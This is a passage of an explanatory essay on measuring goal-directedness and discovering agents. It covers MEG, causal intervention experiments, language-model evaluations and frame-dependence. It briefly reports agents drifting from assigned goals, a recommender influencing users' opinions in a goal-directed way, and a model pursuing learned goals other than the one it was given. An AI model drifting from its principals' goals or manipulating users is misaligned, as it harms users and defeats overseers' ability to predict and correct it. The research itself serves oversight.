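The mouse that goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time gets a utility of +1 for reaching it and −1 for missing it. The cheese is equally likely to be on either side. The mouse's average utility is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, the same as for a mouse that always finds cheese on the left but finds it only 60 per cent of the time on the right. The most random policy with that average goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time, whichever side it is on. This policy is the hypothesis that beat guessing in the first section, so MEG is 0.69 − 0.50 = 0.19 nats. A mouse that never misses has the maximum MEG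 of 0.69 nats.

The lopsided mouse also scores 0.19. Knowing about its weak side could improve an observer's predictions by 0.36 nats per choice, but MEG counts only the part of that improvement that wanting cheese explains.

For a single decision, the most random policies all have the same form:

$$\pi_\beta(d\mid o)=\frac{e^{\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U\mid d,o]}}{\sum_{d'}e^{\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U\mid d',o]}}$$

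The number β sets how strongly the model policy favours better actions. When β is zero, the policy chooses at random, and as β grows, it comes closer to always choosing the best action. For the 80 per cent mouse, β is ln 2, since 2/(2 + ½) = 0.8. In longer tasks, the observer also has to count what each action makes possible later, by working backwards from the last step. The algorithm starts with a guess for β and compares the model policy's average utility with the system's. It raises β if the system does better and lowers β if the system does worse, until the two averages match.

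### Rescaling, bounds and outcomes out of reach

MacDermott and colleagues prove three properties of their measure, the first being that rescaling a utility function or adding a constant to it doesn't change the result. An older method fixes β at 1, so its result depends heavily on the choice of units. For the mouse that goes the correct way 80 per cent of the time, utilities of +1 and −1 lead the older method to predict 88 per cent, which beats guessing by 0.17 nats. With utilities of +2 and −2, it predicts 98 per cent and does worse than guessing.

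The scale factor can also be negative, so a mouse that avoids the cheese 80 per cent of the time scores 0.19 for wanting it. MacDermott and colleagues suggest making the score negative whenever a system does worse than chance. This is sensible if the observer already knows which outcome counts as success, but it does not address Armstrong and Mindermann's argument about reversed goals.

Second, MEG ranges from zero, the score of a system that acts at random, to the sum of ln n_D over all decisions. A system reaches that maximum if there is only one best policy and the system follows it. Ten choices among four options allow up to 13.9 nats, so raw scores from tasks of different sizes are not comparable. Ties also lower the score. If two of four options are always equally good, a system that never makes a mistake scores 0.69 nats per choice instead of 1.39, because the goal does not predict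 which of the two it will pick.

The third is the zero score for outcomes the system cannot affect. Every policy has the same average utility for such outcomes, so only the completely random policy is left after the second step.

### Searching for a goal nobody has named

When nobody knows the goal, the observer chooses target variables and takes the highest MEG over all utility functions of those variables. If the only target is whether the mouse gets the cheese, there are effectively three functions: one that favours cheese, one that favours no cheese and one that is indifferent. For larger problems, MacDermott and colleagues represent the utility function by a neural network and adjust it together with β. The search can stop at a goal that is better than similar goals but not the best overall, so its result is a lower bound on the true maximum.

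The targets must leave out the system's own actions. Otherwise the search can always find the trivial goal "do whatever the system does", and any system that never acts at random scores the maximum because it is the only perfect optimiser of that goal. MacDermott and colleagues therefore think that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would tell us little. Even without the actions, the score depends on which outcomes the observer thought to include, as a later section discusses.

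A theorem in the same paper concerns outcomes on the way to other outcomes. Suppose that the intermediate variables S block every connection between the system's decisions D and a later outcome T, including connections through shared causes. Then

$$\mathrm{MEG}_T(D)\le\mathrm{MEG}_S(D)$$

The proof builds a utility function for S by giving each intermediate state the average utility of the later outcomes it leads to. Any policy then has the same average utility under both functions, so every model policy for T is also a model policy for S. Therefore, if a system's actions affect next week only through their effects on tomorrow, the system must look at least as directed at tomorrow as at next week.

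An invented example shows why shared causes matter. A light is red or green at random. When the light is red, pushing a lever up brings cheese, and when it is green, pushing the lever down does. A mouse that always pushes the lever the correct way scores 0.69 when the target is the cheese. It scores zero when the target is the lever's position, which is up half the time and down the other half. The light influences both the mouse's choice and the arrival of the cheese, so the lever alone does not block every connection between them. When the lever and the light are targets together, the mouse scores 0.69 again.

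The theorem also implies that a high MEG score for a goal does not show that agents pursue it for its own sake. If the forty agents want to finish jobs on time, and their choices are connected to punctuality only through idle capacity, they must score at least as high for idle capacity as for punctuality, even though idle capacity is only a means.

### Two experiments beside a cliff

MacDermott and colleagues tested their algorithms on CliffWorld, a grid of four rows and ten columns. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right without stepping on the cliff between them. Three times in ten, wind blows it one square further up than its move would take it. A goal square is worth +10, a cliff square −10 and any other square −1.

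One experiment mixed random moves into a good policy and measured its maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). MEG for the true reward was 2.4 nats when 10 per cent of moves were random, 0.20 at 50 per cent, and below 0.01 from 70 per cent upwards. When the method had to search for an unknown goal, MEG at the same levels of randomness was 26.1, 2.9 and about 0.1 nats.

The value of 2.4 is surprisingly low, since fully optimal policies scored between 16.8 and 37.8 in the other experiment. A likely reason is that MEG's model policies make serious mistakes less often than minor ones, while a policy with random moves is just as likely to slip next to the cliff as anywhere else. Only a low β makes those slips likely enough, but it predicts the other moves badly. The formula that Orseau and colleagues used for the triangle treats all non-best moves alike and would probably fit such a policy much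 better. So even when the goal is known, a low score may mean that the system's mistakes differ from those MEG's model assumes.

The other experiment kept the policies optimal but made the goal easier by enlarging the goal region:

| Length of goal region (squares) | MEG for the true reward (nats) | MEG for the best goal found (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
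| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

When a goal is easy, more policies do well at it, so success is weaker evidence that the agent is pursuing it. The score for the true reward therefore falls as the goal gets easier, apart from a small rise at the end. The score in the last column stays high because the agent always heads for the nearest goal squares, and the search can find a narrower goal that rewards only those. In the first row, the search found a goal that scored lower than the true reward, which shows that it can miss the best goal.

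For the same reason, "keep between 50 and 500 units idle" would probably score lower than "keep 100 idle" for the forty agents, even if the wider range were the agents' actual goal.

### No cheese, a black hole and a second mouse

Rajcic and Søgaard aim several of their objections at MEG. In their grid without cheese, no path is better than any other. They conclude that the definition is too permissive, since any agent would be perfectly directed towards anything it cannot influence. They concede in a footnote that MEG is zero here, but add that zero is also the highest score any behaviour could get, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed. They are equal, but only at a level of zero, and MEG measures evidence in nats rather than as a share of the maximum, so this case does not show that the definition is too permissive. An observer could detect a mouse searching for the missing cheese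 by calculating utilities in the world as the mouse believes it to be, where the cheese might be in the next corner, but would first have to find out what the mouse believes.

The black hole is a slightly harder case because the mouse's choices do change which squares it visits on the way. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that whether the mouse counts as goal-directed depends on how someone formalises "affecting" the outcome. If the target is whether the mouse ends up in the hole, every policy has the same average utility. The proof that the score is zero requires only this, so the result holds whether or not the causal graph has an arrow from the choice to the outcome. If the target is how soon the mouse gets there, a mouse that takes the shortest route can score well, but that is a different goal, which the mouse's choices do affect.

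Adding a second mouse creates a bigger problem. Both mice smell the cheese, see each other's decision and move at the same time. Each decision influences the other, so the causal graph contains a loop, and the usual way of calculating probabilities from the graph no longer works. Methods from game theory can handle such cases, but the amount of calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. The mice may also reason about each other. For example, if one mouse sees the other walk away from the cheese, it has to decide whether the other is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell.

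An observer can avoid the loop by letting each mouse see only the other's previous move and treating the second mouse's policy as part of the first one's environment. MEG then works as before, and even a bluff can score well if it draws the rival away. But the score holds only against that rival. When forty agents rewrite one another's rules, the 39 policies around any one agent may not stay fixed long enough to measure anything, so the objection largely succeeds in that case.

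Granularity is the most serious problem with using MEG to identify a goal. Rajcic and Søgaard ask whether the mouse wants this piece of cheese or any piece, and whether it wants to eat it now or claim it for later. Goals that always coincide in the observer's experiments get exactly the same score. Swapping the cheese for another piece separates one pair of goals, but someone can always add a further detail that creates another pair. The highest score can also belong to the wrong goal. In CliffWorld, with the largest goal region, the true reward scored 18.9 nats and a goal produced by the search scored 35.4, so an observer who trusted the highest score would have named the wrong goal. MEG can measure how well a given goal predicts behaviour, but it can't identify the one goal a system really has.

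### Language models with a stated task

MEG doesn't separate how hard a system tries from how capable it is. Suppose a mouse's nose is right 80 per cent of the time and the mouse always follows it. An observer who knows only where the cheese is will give this mouse 0.19 nats, the same score as a mouse with a perfect nose that follows it 80 per cent of the time. The formula from the first section, which compares a system's performance with the best it is capable of, distinguishes the two mice. A mouse choosing at random would find the cheese half the time, so the first mouse scores (0.8 − 0.5)/(0.8 − 0.5) = 1, and the second scores (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.6. MEG can also distinguish them, but only if the observer knows what each mouse smelled.

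Everitt and colleagues used that formula to test eight language models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. To measure a model's capabilities, they first gave it each part of a task separately. For the tower of two blocks, for example, they asked it to estimate the height of a single block from noisy readings and recorded its errors. They then ran 10,000 simulations in which a builder made errors of that size and stacked the two blocks that seemed tallest. The average height of these towers is what the model could reach if it applied its abilities as fully to the whole task as to the part.

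The models had four tasks: building the tallest tower, choosing how to divide blocks into two towers of similar height, building those two towers, and doing all of this without being given the heights. When the models built the two towers, a random action replaced one action in five, and an irrelevant Wikipedia passage appeared one time in five. Each model did 30 runs of each task with three, four and five blocks.

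Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness. Neither built the two towers perfectly, but both scored very high for goal-directedness on that task because they did about as well as their separate skills allowed. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. The Gemini models generally did better when the researchers led them through the same steps in one conversation, so long conversations were not the main cause. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped somewhat, but a shortfall remained.

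The models ranked similarly across tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something fairly stable about each model. However, the method assumes that models try harder on small tasks than on large ones, and it tests only for the goal in the prompt. A model that measures each block once may be pursuing another goal it learned in training, such as keeping its answers short.

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied both the behaviour and the internal states of GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model with public weights. They asked it to reach a goal square in 300 grids, ten times each. It chose an optimal move 97 per cent of the time in the smallest grids and 79 per cent in the largest. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so the model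 does not seem to rely on habits such as "go right".

When a key that opened nothing was added, the model picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its non-optimal moves went towards it. When one of two equally short paths to the goal had a useless key on it, the model collected the key 67 per cent of the time. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned from games to associate keys with progress. A score based only on the stated goal would count these detours as noise.

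They also trained a small network to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity, and it identified roughly 70 to 75 per cent of the squares correctly. The model's moves were optimal on the reconstructed map 82.5 per cent of the time, and 57.9 per cent of the moves that were wrong in the real grid were right on that map. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many failures come from an inaccurate internal picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness. The evidence for this is suggestive at best, because the real grid predicted the moves slightly better overall, at about 87 per cent, and even random wrong moves may often be right on a map that contains errors. When they altered the internal activity in a single layer, the model's choices did not change.

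A score measured early in a run may also not hold later. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) gave agents a goal and then exposed them to competing objectives. The best agent kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens (mostly words or parts of words), but every model drifted to some degree.

In all three studies, the researchers wrote the task themselves, so they could say what counted as success. An observer of the forty agents would have to search for a goal, and would face all the problems seen in CliffWorld.

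### Running policies the system does not follow

A record of the system's own choices shows how much utility the system achieved. The algorithm also requires the utility that each model policy would have achieved, and most of those policies do things that the system never did. MacDermott and colleagues therefore state that observational data alone is not enough. Their method requires the ability to run other policies in the same environment and measure the results, but it does not require a causal graph.

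Someone who only watches the forty agents sees what happens when they stop copies during a shortage. If the agents have never turned jobs away in a shortage, the observer does not know how much capacity that would have freed, and so cannot tell whether stopping copies was the best choice, the worst or one of many equally good ones. Withdrawing machines would not provide this information, because the agents would still choose their own response. The observer would need to control some agents' actions or use an accurate enough simulator of the pool of machines. Even then, the score would apply only to the conditions in which it was measured. A goal that predicts choices well in those conditions may predict poorly once someone changes the effects of the agents' actions.

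## Finding agents through causal experiments

Kenton and colleagues propose defining an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently. An experimenter can therefore test for agency by changing the effects of a system's actions and checking whether its policy adapts. Past behaviour rarely settles the question, because the definition concerns what the system would do in conditions that may never have arisen. Their procedure uses experimental results to produce a diagram showing which variables are decisions and which outcomes those decisions are meant to bring about.

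### Rules that respond to other rules

The diagrams are causal graphs, in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly affects the second. For the mouse on the ice, one arrow runs from the direction it chooses to the square where it ends up, and another runs from that square to whether it gets the cheese. A wind-up toy that always rolled right would have the same graph, so the graph does not show whether anything is choosing for a reason.

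Kenton and colleagues therefore add a mechanism variable for each of the three, which represents the rule that governs it. These are the mouse's decision rule, how slippery the ice is and how often the cheese is on the right. An arrow from the cheese rule to the decision rule means that changing how often the cheese is on the right changes how the mouse chooses.

Most physical rules stay the same when other rules change. For example, countries lie at different altitudes, but temperature depends on altitude in the same way in all of them. Many methods of causal inference assume that every rule is independent of the others. Kenton and colleagues point out that this assumption fails for an agent's decision rule, which depends on the consequences of the agent's decisions.

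Under the original conditions, going right finds the cheese 70 per cent of the time. If the experimenter leaves the ice alone but puts the cheese on the right only 10 per cent of the time, this falls to 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.30, and a mouse that knows about the change should go left. The table compares a mouse that seeks cheese with two mice that follow simpler rules:

| Moves as intended | Cheese on the right | Going right finds cheese | Seeks cheese | Heads for the cheese's usual side | Always goes right |
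|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 90% | 70% | Right | Right | Right |
| 75% | 10% | 30% | Left | Left | Right |
| 25% | 90% | 30% | Left | Right | Right |
| 25% | 10% | 70% | Right | Left | Right |

An experimenter who only moved the cheese could not tell the first two mice apart. They behave differently once the ice is so slippery that a mouse usually ends up on the side it was trying to avoid.

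The arrow from the cheese rule to the decision rule summarises learning over repeated trials, so it does not run backwards in time, even though the mouse chooses before it finds out where the cheese is. What the mouse did and found on the first trial can affect its decision rule on the second. Omitting the first trial's events from the diagram leaves a direct arrow from the cheese rule to the mouse's later decision rule. The experimenter therefore has to keep a change to the cheese rule in place long enough for the mouse to discover it.

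### From experiments to decisions and goals

The procedure has four steps:

1. Take two variables, W and V, and hold all the others fixed. Vary W and draw an arrow from W to V if V changes. Repeat this for every ordered pair, including the mechanism variables.
2. For each arrow from W's rule to V's rule, stop W from affecting anything else. If V's rule still responds to W's rule, W may matter for its own sake.
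3. Now stop V from affecting anything else. If V's rule no longer responds, it had been responding because of what V leads to.
4. If an arrow passes both checks, label V a decision and W a utility, meaning an outcome that the decision is for. Decisions and utilities that such arrows link together belong to the same agent.

In symbols, the first step draws an arrow from W to V if, for some setting y of all the other variables Y and some pair of values w and w′,

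$$P(V\mid \mathrm{do}(W=w,\,Y=y))\neq P(V\mid \mathrm{do}(W=w',\,Y=y))$$

where "do" means that the experimenter sets the variable instead of merely observing it.

The second step shows that the mouse's position is only a means to the cheese. If the experimenter hands out cheese at random, regardless of where the mouse ends up, a mouse that seeks cheese has no reason to respond to how slippery the ice is. Getting the cheese has no further effects in this graph, so the second step has nothing to cut, and the mouse still responds to where the cheese usually is.

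For the third step, the experimenter can make the ice so slippery that the mouse's choice does not affect where it ends up. A mouse that seeks cheese then has no reason to respond to the cheese's location. The mouse that heads for the cheese's usual side keeps doing so, and the procedure does not count its choice as a decision. This seems right for a mouse that follows a fixed rule, but a real mouse that wanted cheese might also keep walking towards it out of habit, so the procedure would miss a real decision.

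The third step also excludes rules that adapt for no further purpose. Kenton and colleagues discuss a content recommender that uses a model of its users to predict their clicks. If developers fit this model to past clicks, its predictions change whenever users start to react differently. The predictions would change even if nothing depended on them, so they are not decisions.

This example also exposed a gap in an earlier safety analysis, which had concluded that the recommender had no incentive to influence its users' opinions because it was maximising predicted clicks instead of real ones. Including the mechanism variables reveals a path from how content changes people's opinions, through the fitted model, to what the system recommends. Under this reading of the design, the recommender adapts to how its recommendations influence people, and Kenton and colleagues interpret this as influencing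 them in a goal-directed way.

### What the correctness theorem assumes

Kenton and colleagues give fairly weak conditions under which the procedure should find a decision. The variables must include the outcome the agent is pursuing, or an intermediate step towards it, and this must matter enough to shape the agent's behaviour. The observer must also be able to make changes that alter the agent's best policy and that the agent can respond to. Even when these conditions hold, the procedure may also label other variables as decisions.

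They need five stronger assumptions to exclude such false positives:

1. Each agent's decisions and utilities form one connected group, separate from every other agent's. Two agents with a shared goal break this assumption, as a later section discusses.
2. Whatever the observer changes, every agent responds with the best policy available to it, given what the others do.
3. Agents choose between equally good policies in a fixed order of preference, so they never switch without a reason.
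4. Only decisions have rules that pass both checks, in steps 2 and 3.
5. The observer can make any variable follow any fixed function of its causes.

The theorem states that if all five assumptions hold, the procedure identifies every decision, utility and agent correctly. The proof that it finds a real decision starts with rules that give the agent a utility of 1 if it chooses option 1, and 0 otherwise, so the agent chooses option 1. Reversing the utility's rule makes the agent choose option 0, so the procedure draws an arrow from that rule to the decision's rule. If the choice no longer affects anything, all options are equally good, and under the third assumption the agent doesn't switch between them. The arrow therefore passes both checks.

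The proof that nothing else looks like a decision relies on the fourth assumption, which is nearly the same claim. The theorem therefore does little to reassure an observer who suspects that some rule adapts to its consequences without being an agent's decision.

The second and fifth assumptions are also demanding. Few real systems find the best policy after every change, and an observer can seldom rewrite every rule. In a critique of Kenton et al. on LessWrong, Roman Leventov argued that a mechanism is purely a product of the modeller's imagination if nobody can intervene on it and it can be observed only through the variable it governs. In *Discovering Agents (Abstract Reprint)*, Kenton et al. claim only to discover the presence of agents "given a set of variables and under certain assumptions".

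### Thermostats and frozen policies

Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat as an agent only together with its design process. They treat most policies trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, the same way. Such a policy is frozen after training, so it would adapt to a change in the effects of its actions only if it were retrained.

Kenton and colleagues posted a summary on the AI Alignment Forum, and in the comments one of them, Tom Everitt, applied the same reasoning to a spinal reflex. He thinks the reflex reflects a decision by evolution, because it would be different if humans had evolved in a different world. He distinguished such cases from "proper agents", such as people, who can adapt to a new environment without evolving again.

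Whether a system adapts depends partly on how long the observer waits. In *Agency from a causal perspective*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues compare a person who puts on a coat when it gets cold with a species that grows warmer fur over many generations. They suggest measuring how quickly and how well a system adapts, and to how many kinds of change.

A policy can also adapt while its parameters stay frozen. MacDermott and colleagues note that people can teach a language model some things through its prompt. If a model is told that the "archive" command now deletes files and switches to another command to keep them, it has adapted to a change in the consequences of its actions. An observer should therefore test such a model instead of assuming that fixed parameters mean fixed behaviour.

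Including the creation process helps an observer predict what the next version of a system will do, but it helps less with predicting what the present version will do tomorrow. If engineers retuned the forty agents every Monday and the agents adapted only on Mondays, the adaptation would be evidence about the agents and engineers together.

### How many experiments it takes

Drawing the arrows can take a very large number of experiments. Three binary variables and their three mechanism variables, each with two settings, make 6 × 5 = 30 ordered pairs. For each pair, the other four variables have 2⁴ = 16 combinations of settings, so the observer may need 30 × 16 = 480 comparisons. Ten variables and their mechanisms make 380 pairs with 2¹⁸ combinations each, or about 100 million comparisons. In the comments on the summary he wrote with colleagues, Zachary Kenton estimated that the running time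 grows with the square of the number of variables. His estimate matches the growth in the number of pairs but seems to leave out the settings of the other variables.

These figures are upper bounds because the procedure stops testing a pair as soon as it finds a difference. Kenton and colleagues also mention faster methods, though these usually require more assumptions. An observer can also rule out many arrows in advance, because the model does not allow the events of a single trial to change a rule. An observer who only wants to know what affects the mouse's decision rule needs four comparisons, all between rows of the table above. With ten variables, the same question takes up to 2,304 comparisons (9 × 2⁸).

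But each comparison requires enough trials to measure two probability distributions, and the second and third steps of the procedure need further experiments. Two settings per rule may also be too few. A binary variable with one binary cause can copy the cause, reverse it, stay at 0 or stay at 1, and the fifth assumption requires all four settings.

Existing data can sometimes replace an experiment. Bellot and colleagues calculate how precisely such data can predict a system's preferences after an intervention, assuming that the system correctly predicts the effects of its actions under the original conditions. In their medical example, the intervention is a drug that changes blood pressure. The system could believe that, for patients on the drug, treatment 1 is anywhere from 40 percentage points worse than treatment 0 to 80 points better. The range is wide because only 40 per cent of the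 recorded patients already had the blood pressure that the drug would produce.

Suppose that 90 per cent had it, and that treatment 1 worked for all of them while treatment 0 failed for two thirds of them, or 60 per cent of everyone. Treatment 1 would then be better by at least 0.9 + 0.6 − 1 = 0.5, or 50 percentage points, so the observer could rule out treatment 0 without giving anyone the drug. This works only if the observer already knows what the system is maximising.

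In the discussion of Kenton and colleagues' work, Everitt accepted that no algorithm can yet list all the agents in an environment. He thinks the experiment is valuable mainly because someone could run it in principle, which makes arguments about agency more precise.

### Adapting without trial and error

The homeostat described earlier adapts to a reversed connection by trying random settings until one works. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) consider an agent that knows what has changed and must choose well straight away, without practice. They prove that any agent that can do this for a large enough set of changes must have learned a causal model of its environment.

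An invented game shows how choices can reveal such a model. An agent guesses whether a hidden ball is red or blue and scores a point if it is right. The experimenter announces that a certain share of the balls, chosen at random, will be replaced with blue ones. The agent guesses red until that share passes 37.5 per cent, then switches to blue. At the switching point both guesses must be equally good, so the agent is treating half of the balls as red. Since 62.5 per cent of the balls are originals, it must be treating 0.5/0.625 = 80 per cent of them as red.

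Other changes can show what the agent treats as a cause. Suppose the box around the ball is sometimes green, and the agent cannot see it. If the experimenter announces that every box will be painted green from now on and the switching point moves, the agent is treating the box's colour as a cause of the ball's colour. If the two colours are correlated only because the same factory chooses both, painting the box should not move the switching point.

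The proof uses the same idea of mixing changes and finding where the best choice switches. If the agent always chooses optimally, its choices determine the causal graph and the probabilities for everything that affects its utility, except in a few finely tuned cases. If its choices are slightly worse than optimal, the errors in the reconstructed model grow in proportion to the shortfall. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that a good enough causal model can be used to find good policies after a change.

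The result requires the agent to cope with changes to every variable in the environment, and the reconstruction assumes that the observer knows the agent's utility function. The result also covers only decisions that do not affect the environment, such as a diagnosis. This excludes the mouse, because its choice affects where it ends up. Richens and Everitt expected the result to extend to such cases, and *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) cites a later paper in which, according to its title, the result holds "even under mediation".

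Other work varies the goal instead of the environment. *General agents contain world models* (2025) gives a similar result for agents that can pursue many goals, but finds that an agent looking only one step ahead does not need to learn how its actions change the world. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) covers settings where the agent sees only part of its environment and chance plays a role.

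*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) defines an agent as a map from every possible change to the policy the agent would then follow. A causal experiment measures a few entries of that map. If a system adapts well to many announced changes without practice, the theorem implies that a fixed reactive rule is a poor explanation of its behaviour. But a causal model is not by itself evidence of a goal, since a weather simulator can contain a good causal model without pursuing anything.

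### Making it useless to stop copies

In the forty-agent case, the consequence of stopping a copy is the most informative one to change. Suppose the agents usually free capacity by stopping copies. The observer could treat interrupted jobs as a sign that a copy has stopped, and withdraw one idle unit for each unit this frees. Stopping copies would then no longer raise idle capacity, but turning jobs away still would.

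If the agents are pursuing 100 idle units, they should learn to turn jobs away during a shortage, and go back to stopping copies some time after the observer lifts the rule. Neither the reactive rule nor the scheduler's limit would produce this switch. Selection among copies could produce a similar response, though probably more slowly, and a later section discusses how to distinguish it from goal-directed behaviour.

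The withdrawals could affect the agents by leaving fewer machines. The observer therefore needs comparison periods with the same number of withdrawals, but at times unrelated to when copies stop. The agents also constantly rewrite their routing rules, so they might have started turning jobs away anyway. To check this, the observer could run eight long periods and apply the new rule in four of them, chosen at random. There are 70 ways to choose four periods out of eight, so if the rule had no effect, there would be a 1 in 70 chance that the four chosen periods were the four with the most rejected jobs.

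The agents also need some way to find out about the change. If they receive a figure for idle capacity, they could notice over many shortages that stopping copies no longer raises it. Otherwise, they might notice only that jobs keep running late. If they don't respond, it could be because they have no such goal, never discovered the change, know of no other way to free capacity, or value finished jobs too highly to turn any away.

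The operator could reduce this uncertainty by telling the agents, in messages they already read, that stopping a copy no longer frees capacity. The message should not mention turning jobs away, or the agents might follow it as an instruction. An agent that has to work out the change for itself faces a harder problem. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* describes one way to do this, in which a planner tracks the probability of each combination of world state and possible change.

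If the agents do switch to turning jobs away, the observer can use the second step to check whether they free capacity only as a means to something else. The observer relaxes every deadline until idle capacity no longer affects whether jobs finish on time. If the agents' choices then stop depending on which action frees capacity, they probably freed it to help jobs finish on time. In the third step, the observer could add and withdraw machines to hold idle capacity at 80 units whatever the agents do. Agents that free capacity to reach 100 units should eventually give up, whereas agents following a fixed rule would carry on.

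All of this assumes that the observer can separate what the agents do on one occasion from the rule they follow. Leventov objected to Kenton and colleagues that agents capable of reflection can change their policy after a single event, so withdrawing machines once might change the rules the observer is trying to measure. Ryan Carey, commenting on Kenton and colleagues' summary, objected more broadly that nothing in a physical system marks which part is its policy. When one of the forty agents rewrites another's routing rule, an observer could treat the rewrite as an action or as a change of policy. Everitt replied that the division follows naturally when the same situation repeats, as it does for the mouse. But the forty agents start and stop copies between shortages, so the later situation may not contain the same variables.

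## Choosing variables and boundaries when connections keep changing

Before running a causal experiment, an observer has to choose which variables to include, and a different choice can change the result even if the system stays the same. Kenton and colleagues show this with a thermometer. A designer draws a blueprint, someone builds a thermometer from it, and the readings are either correct or not. Their discovery procedure labels each variable a decision, a utility or, if it is neither, a chance variable. The thermometer can get any of the three labels:

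| Variables included | Blueprint | Thermometer | Correct reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | Decision | Chance | Utility |
| Thermometer and reading | (left out) | Decision | Utility |
| Blueprint and thermometer | Decision | Utility | (left out) |

A model that includes the blueprint, the thermometer and the reading shows that the designer would draw a different blueprint if people started measuring temperature on another scale, so the blueprint is a decision and the correct reading is its utility. If the model omits the blueprint, a change of scale seems to change the thermometer directly, so the thermometer looks like the decision. If the model omits the reading, the designer seems to want a certain kind of thermometer for its own sake.

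In general, if the true utility is missing, the procedure labels that utility's direct causes as utilities. If a decision is missing, the procedure labels the variables that decision directly affects as decisions. For example, if the forty agents free capacity only to finish jobs on time, an observer who leaves out punctuality will probably conclude that their goal is idle capacity.

The three results for the thermometer do not contradict each other, because each label is a claim about a particular set of variables. When the graph includes the blueprint, the thermometer's rule describes how the thermometer depends on the blueprint, but without the blueprint, the rule only describes how likely each kind of thermometer is.

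### Which rules for choosing variables survive rewiring

Kenton and colleagues give several rules for choosing variables, and rewiring breaks most of them:

- **Relevance.** Each variable should describe something valuable in itself or something an agent can use to influence the world. Rewiring rarely affects this.
- **Clear procedures.** The observer must know how to measure and set each variable and its rule. This fails for "where agent 12 sends its jobs" once agent 12 has stopped.
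- **Complete values.** A variable's values must cover every possibility without overlapping. "Which of the forty agents gets the job" no longer does so when a new copy starts.
- **Logical independence.** No value of one variable may rule out a value of another. If agent 12 has stopped, it cannot have five jobs waiting.

Idle capacity satisfies all four rules. But in a pool of fixed size, the observer cannot also include capacity in use, because each determines the other.

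The level of detail also affects which agents a graph contains. Kenton and colleagues discuss a learning program with a critic, which predicts the reward for each action, and an actor, which picks the action the critic rates highest. A detailed graph contains two agents, because the actor follows the critic's ratings and the critic tries to match them to the real rewards. A graph with only the action, its effect on the world and the reward contains a single agent seeking reward. Both graphs are accurate. A detailed graph that treats only the critic as an agent is wrong, because it implies that the program is not trying to influence the reward.

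### Whether agency depends on the frame

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* extends this point to agency as a whole. It starts from a definition of an agent as a system that has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to that goal. The paper argues that each of these four properties depends on a choice the observer makes, and it calls these choices together a reference frame.

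In an example from the physicist Niels Bohr, a stick can count as part of the person holding it or as part of the surroundings, depending on what the person is doing with it. Similarly, when a program learns with a neural network, an observer can draw the agent's boundary around the whole network or around only its last few layers. The best policy can differ between these two choices.

According to the paper, a causal test for whether a system is the source of its actions depends on which variables the observer includes, as with the thermometer. This is true even though the question seems clearer, because a bird flaps its own wings, whereas a wall falls when a wrecking ball hits it.

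Any system can be described as pursuing some goal, so the observer has to choose a principle for ruling out empty goals. One option is to require the goal to be useful for prediction.

Whether a system adapts depends on what counts as a change in behaviour. If a policy gives a fixed response to each input, one observer can say it adapts because its output changes with the input, while another can say it never adapts because the same input always gets the same response.

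*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* calls these choices arbitrary, though it argues philosophically and offers no formal proof. The tests are better described as conditional on the observer's choice of variables, boundary and candidate goals. A car's speed also depends on a frame of reference, but a speed camera's readings are not arbitrary. Similarly, once the observer has made these choices, whether the mouse on the ice changes direction does not depend on what the observer wants.

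The comparison with speed is imperfect, because physicists can convert a speed from one frame to another and the paper offers no such conversion for agency. The paper does suggest choosing frames by how well they predict or explain. Observers who draw different boundaries can still predict the same measurement, such as tomorrow's idle capacity, and compare their errors. Choosing the frame after seeing the results is a greater danger, because someone who tries enough frames can probably find one that supports the conclusion they want.

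### Fast behaviour, slow rewiring and the length of the experiment

Kenton and colleagues merge repeated rounds into one graph. The experimenter sets a merged variable in every round but measures it only in the later rounds, once learning has settled. This requires every round to contain the same variables, and the decision rule to have stopped changing by the later rounds.

When a system's connections keep changing, the observer has to compare three lengths of time: how long the system takes to respond to an event, how long it goes between changes, and how long the experiment lasts. A test can work if the experiment is either much shorter or much longer than the time between changes.

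A short experiment measures the system's present rules. Suppose the observer needs to see 100 shortages at ten minutes each, which takes 16 hours and 40 minutes. If rewrites happen at random times, once every ten days on average, the experiment has a 93 per cent chance of finishing without one. If they happen once a day, the chance is 50 per cent. If each of the forty agents gets a new rule once a day, a rewrite happens somewhere in the pool every 36 minutes on average. An experiment on one agent might still finish before that agent's rule changes, but one that needs all forty rules to stay the same almost certainly would not.

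In a long experiment, the observer treats the rewriting as part of how the system adapts. The observer holds each condition for a period of many rewrites and measures average behaviour. The individual rules can keep changing as long as the averages settle, which the observer can check by comparing the third and fourth quarters of each period. With daily rewrites and 20 rewrites per period, an experiment with eight periods would last 160 days.

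If the experiment spans only a few rewrites, the observer cannot easily tell whether the system adapted or just happened to change. The observer can get around this by picking the condition at random for each shortage, so that rewrites affect both conditions about equally. But this shows only the system's immediate reaction, because the system never has time to adapt to a lasting change, which is what the causal test is about. If even the averages never settle, the system has no stable rule for the test to measure.

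### Reaching a goal through the decision rule

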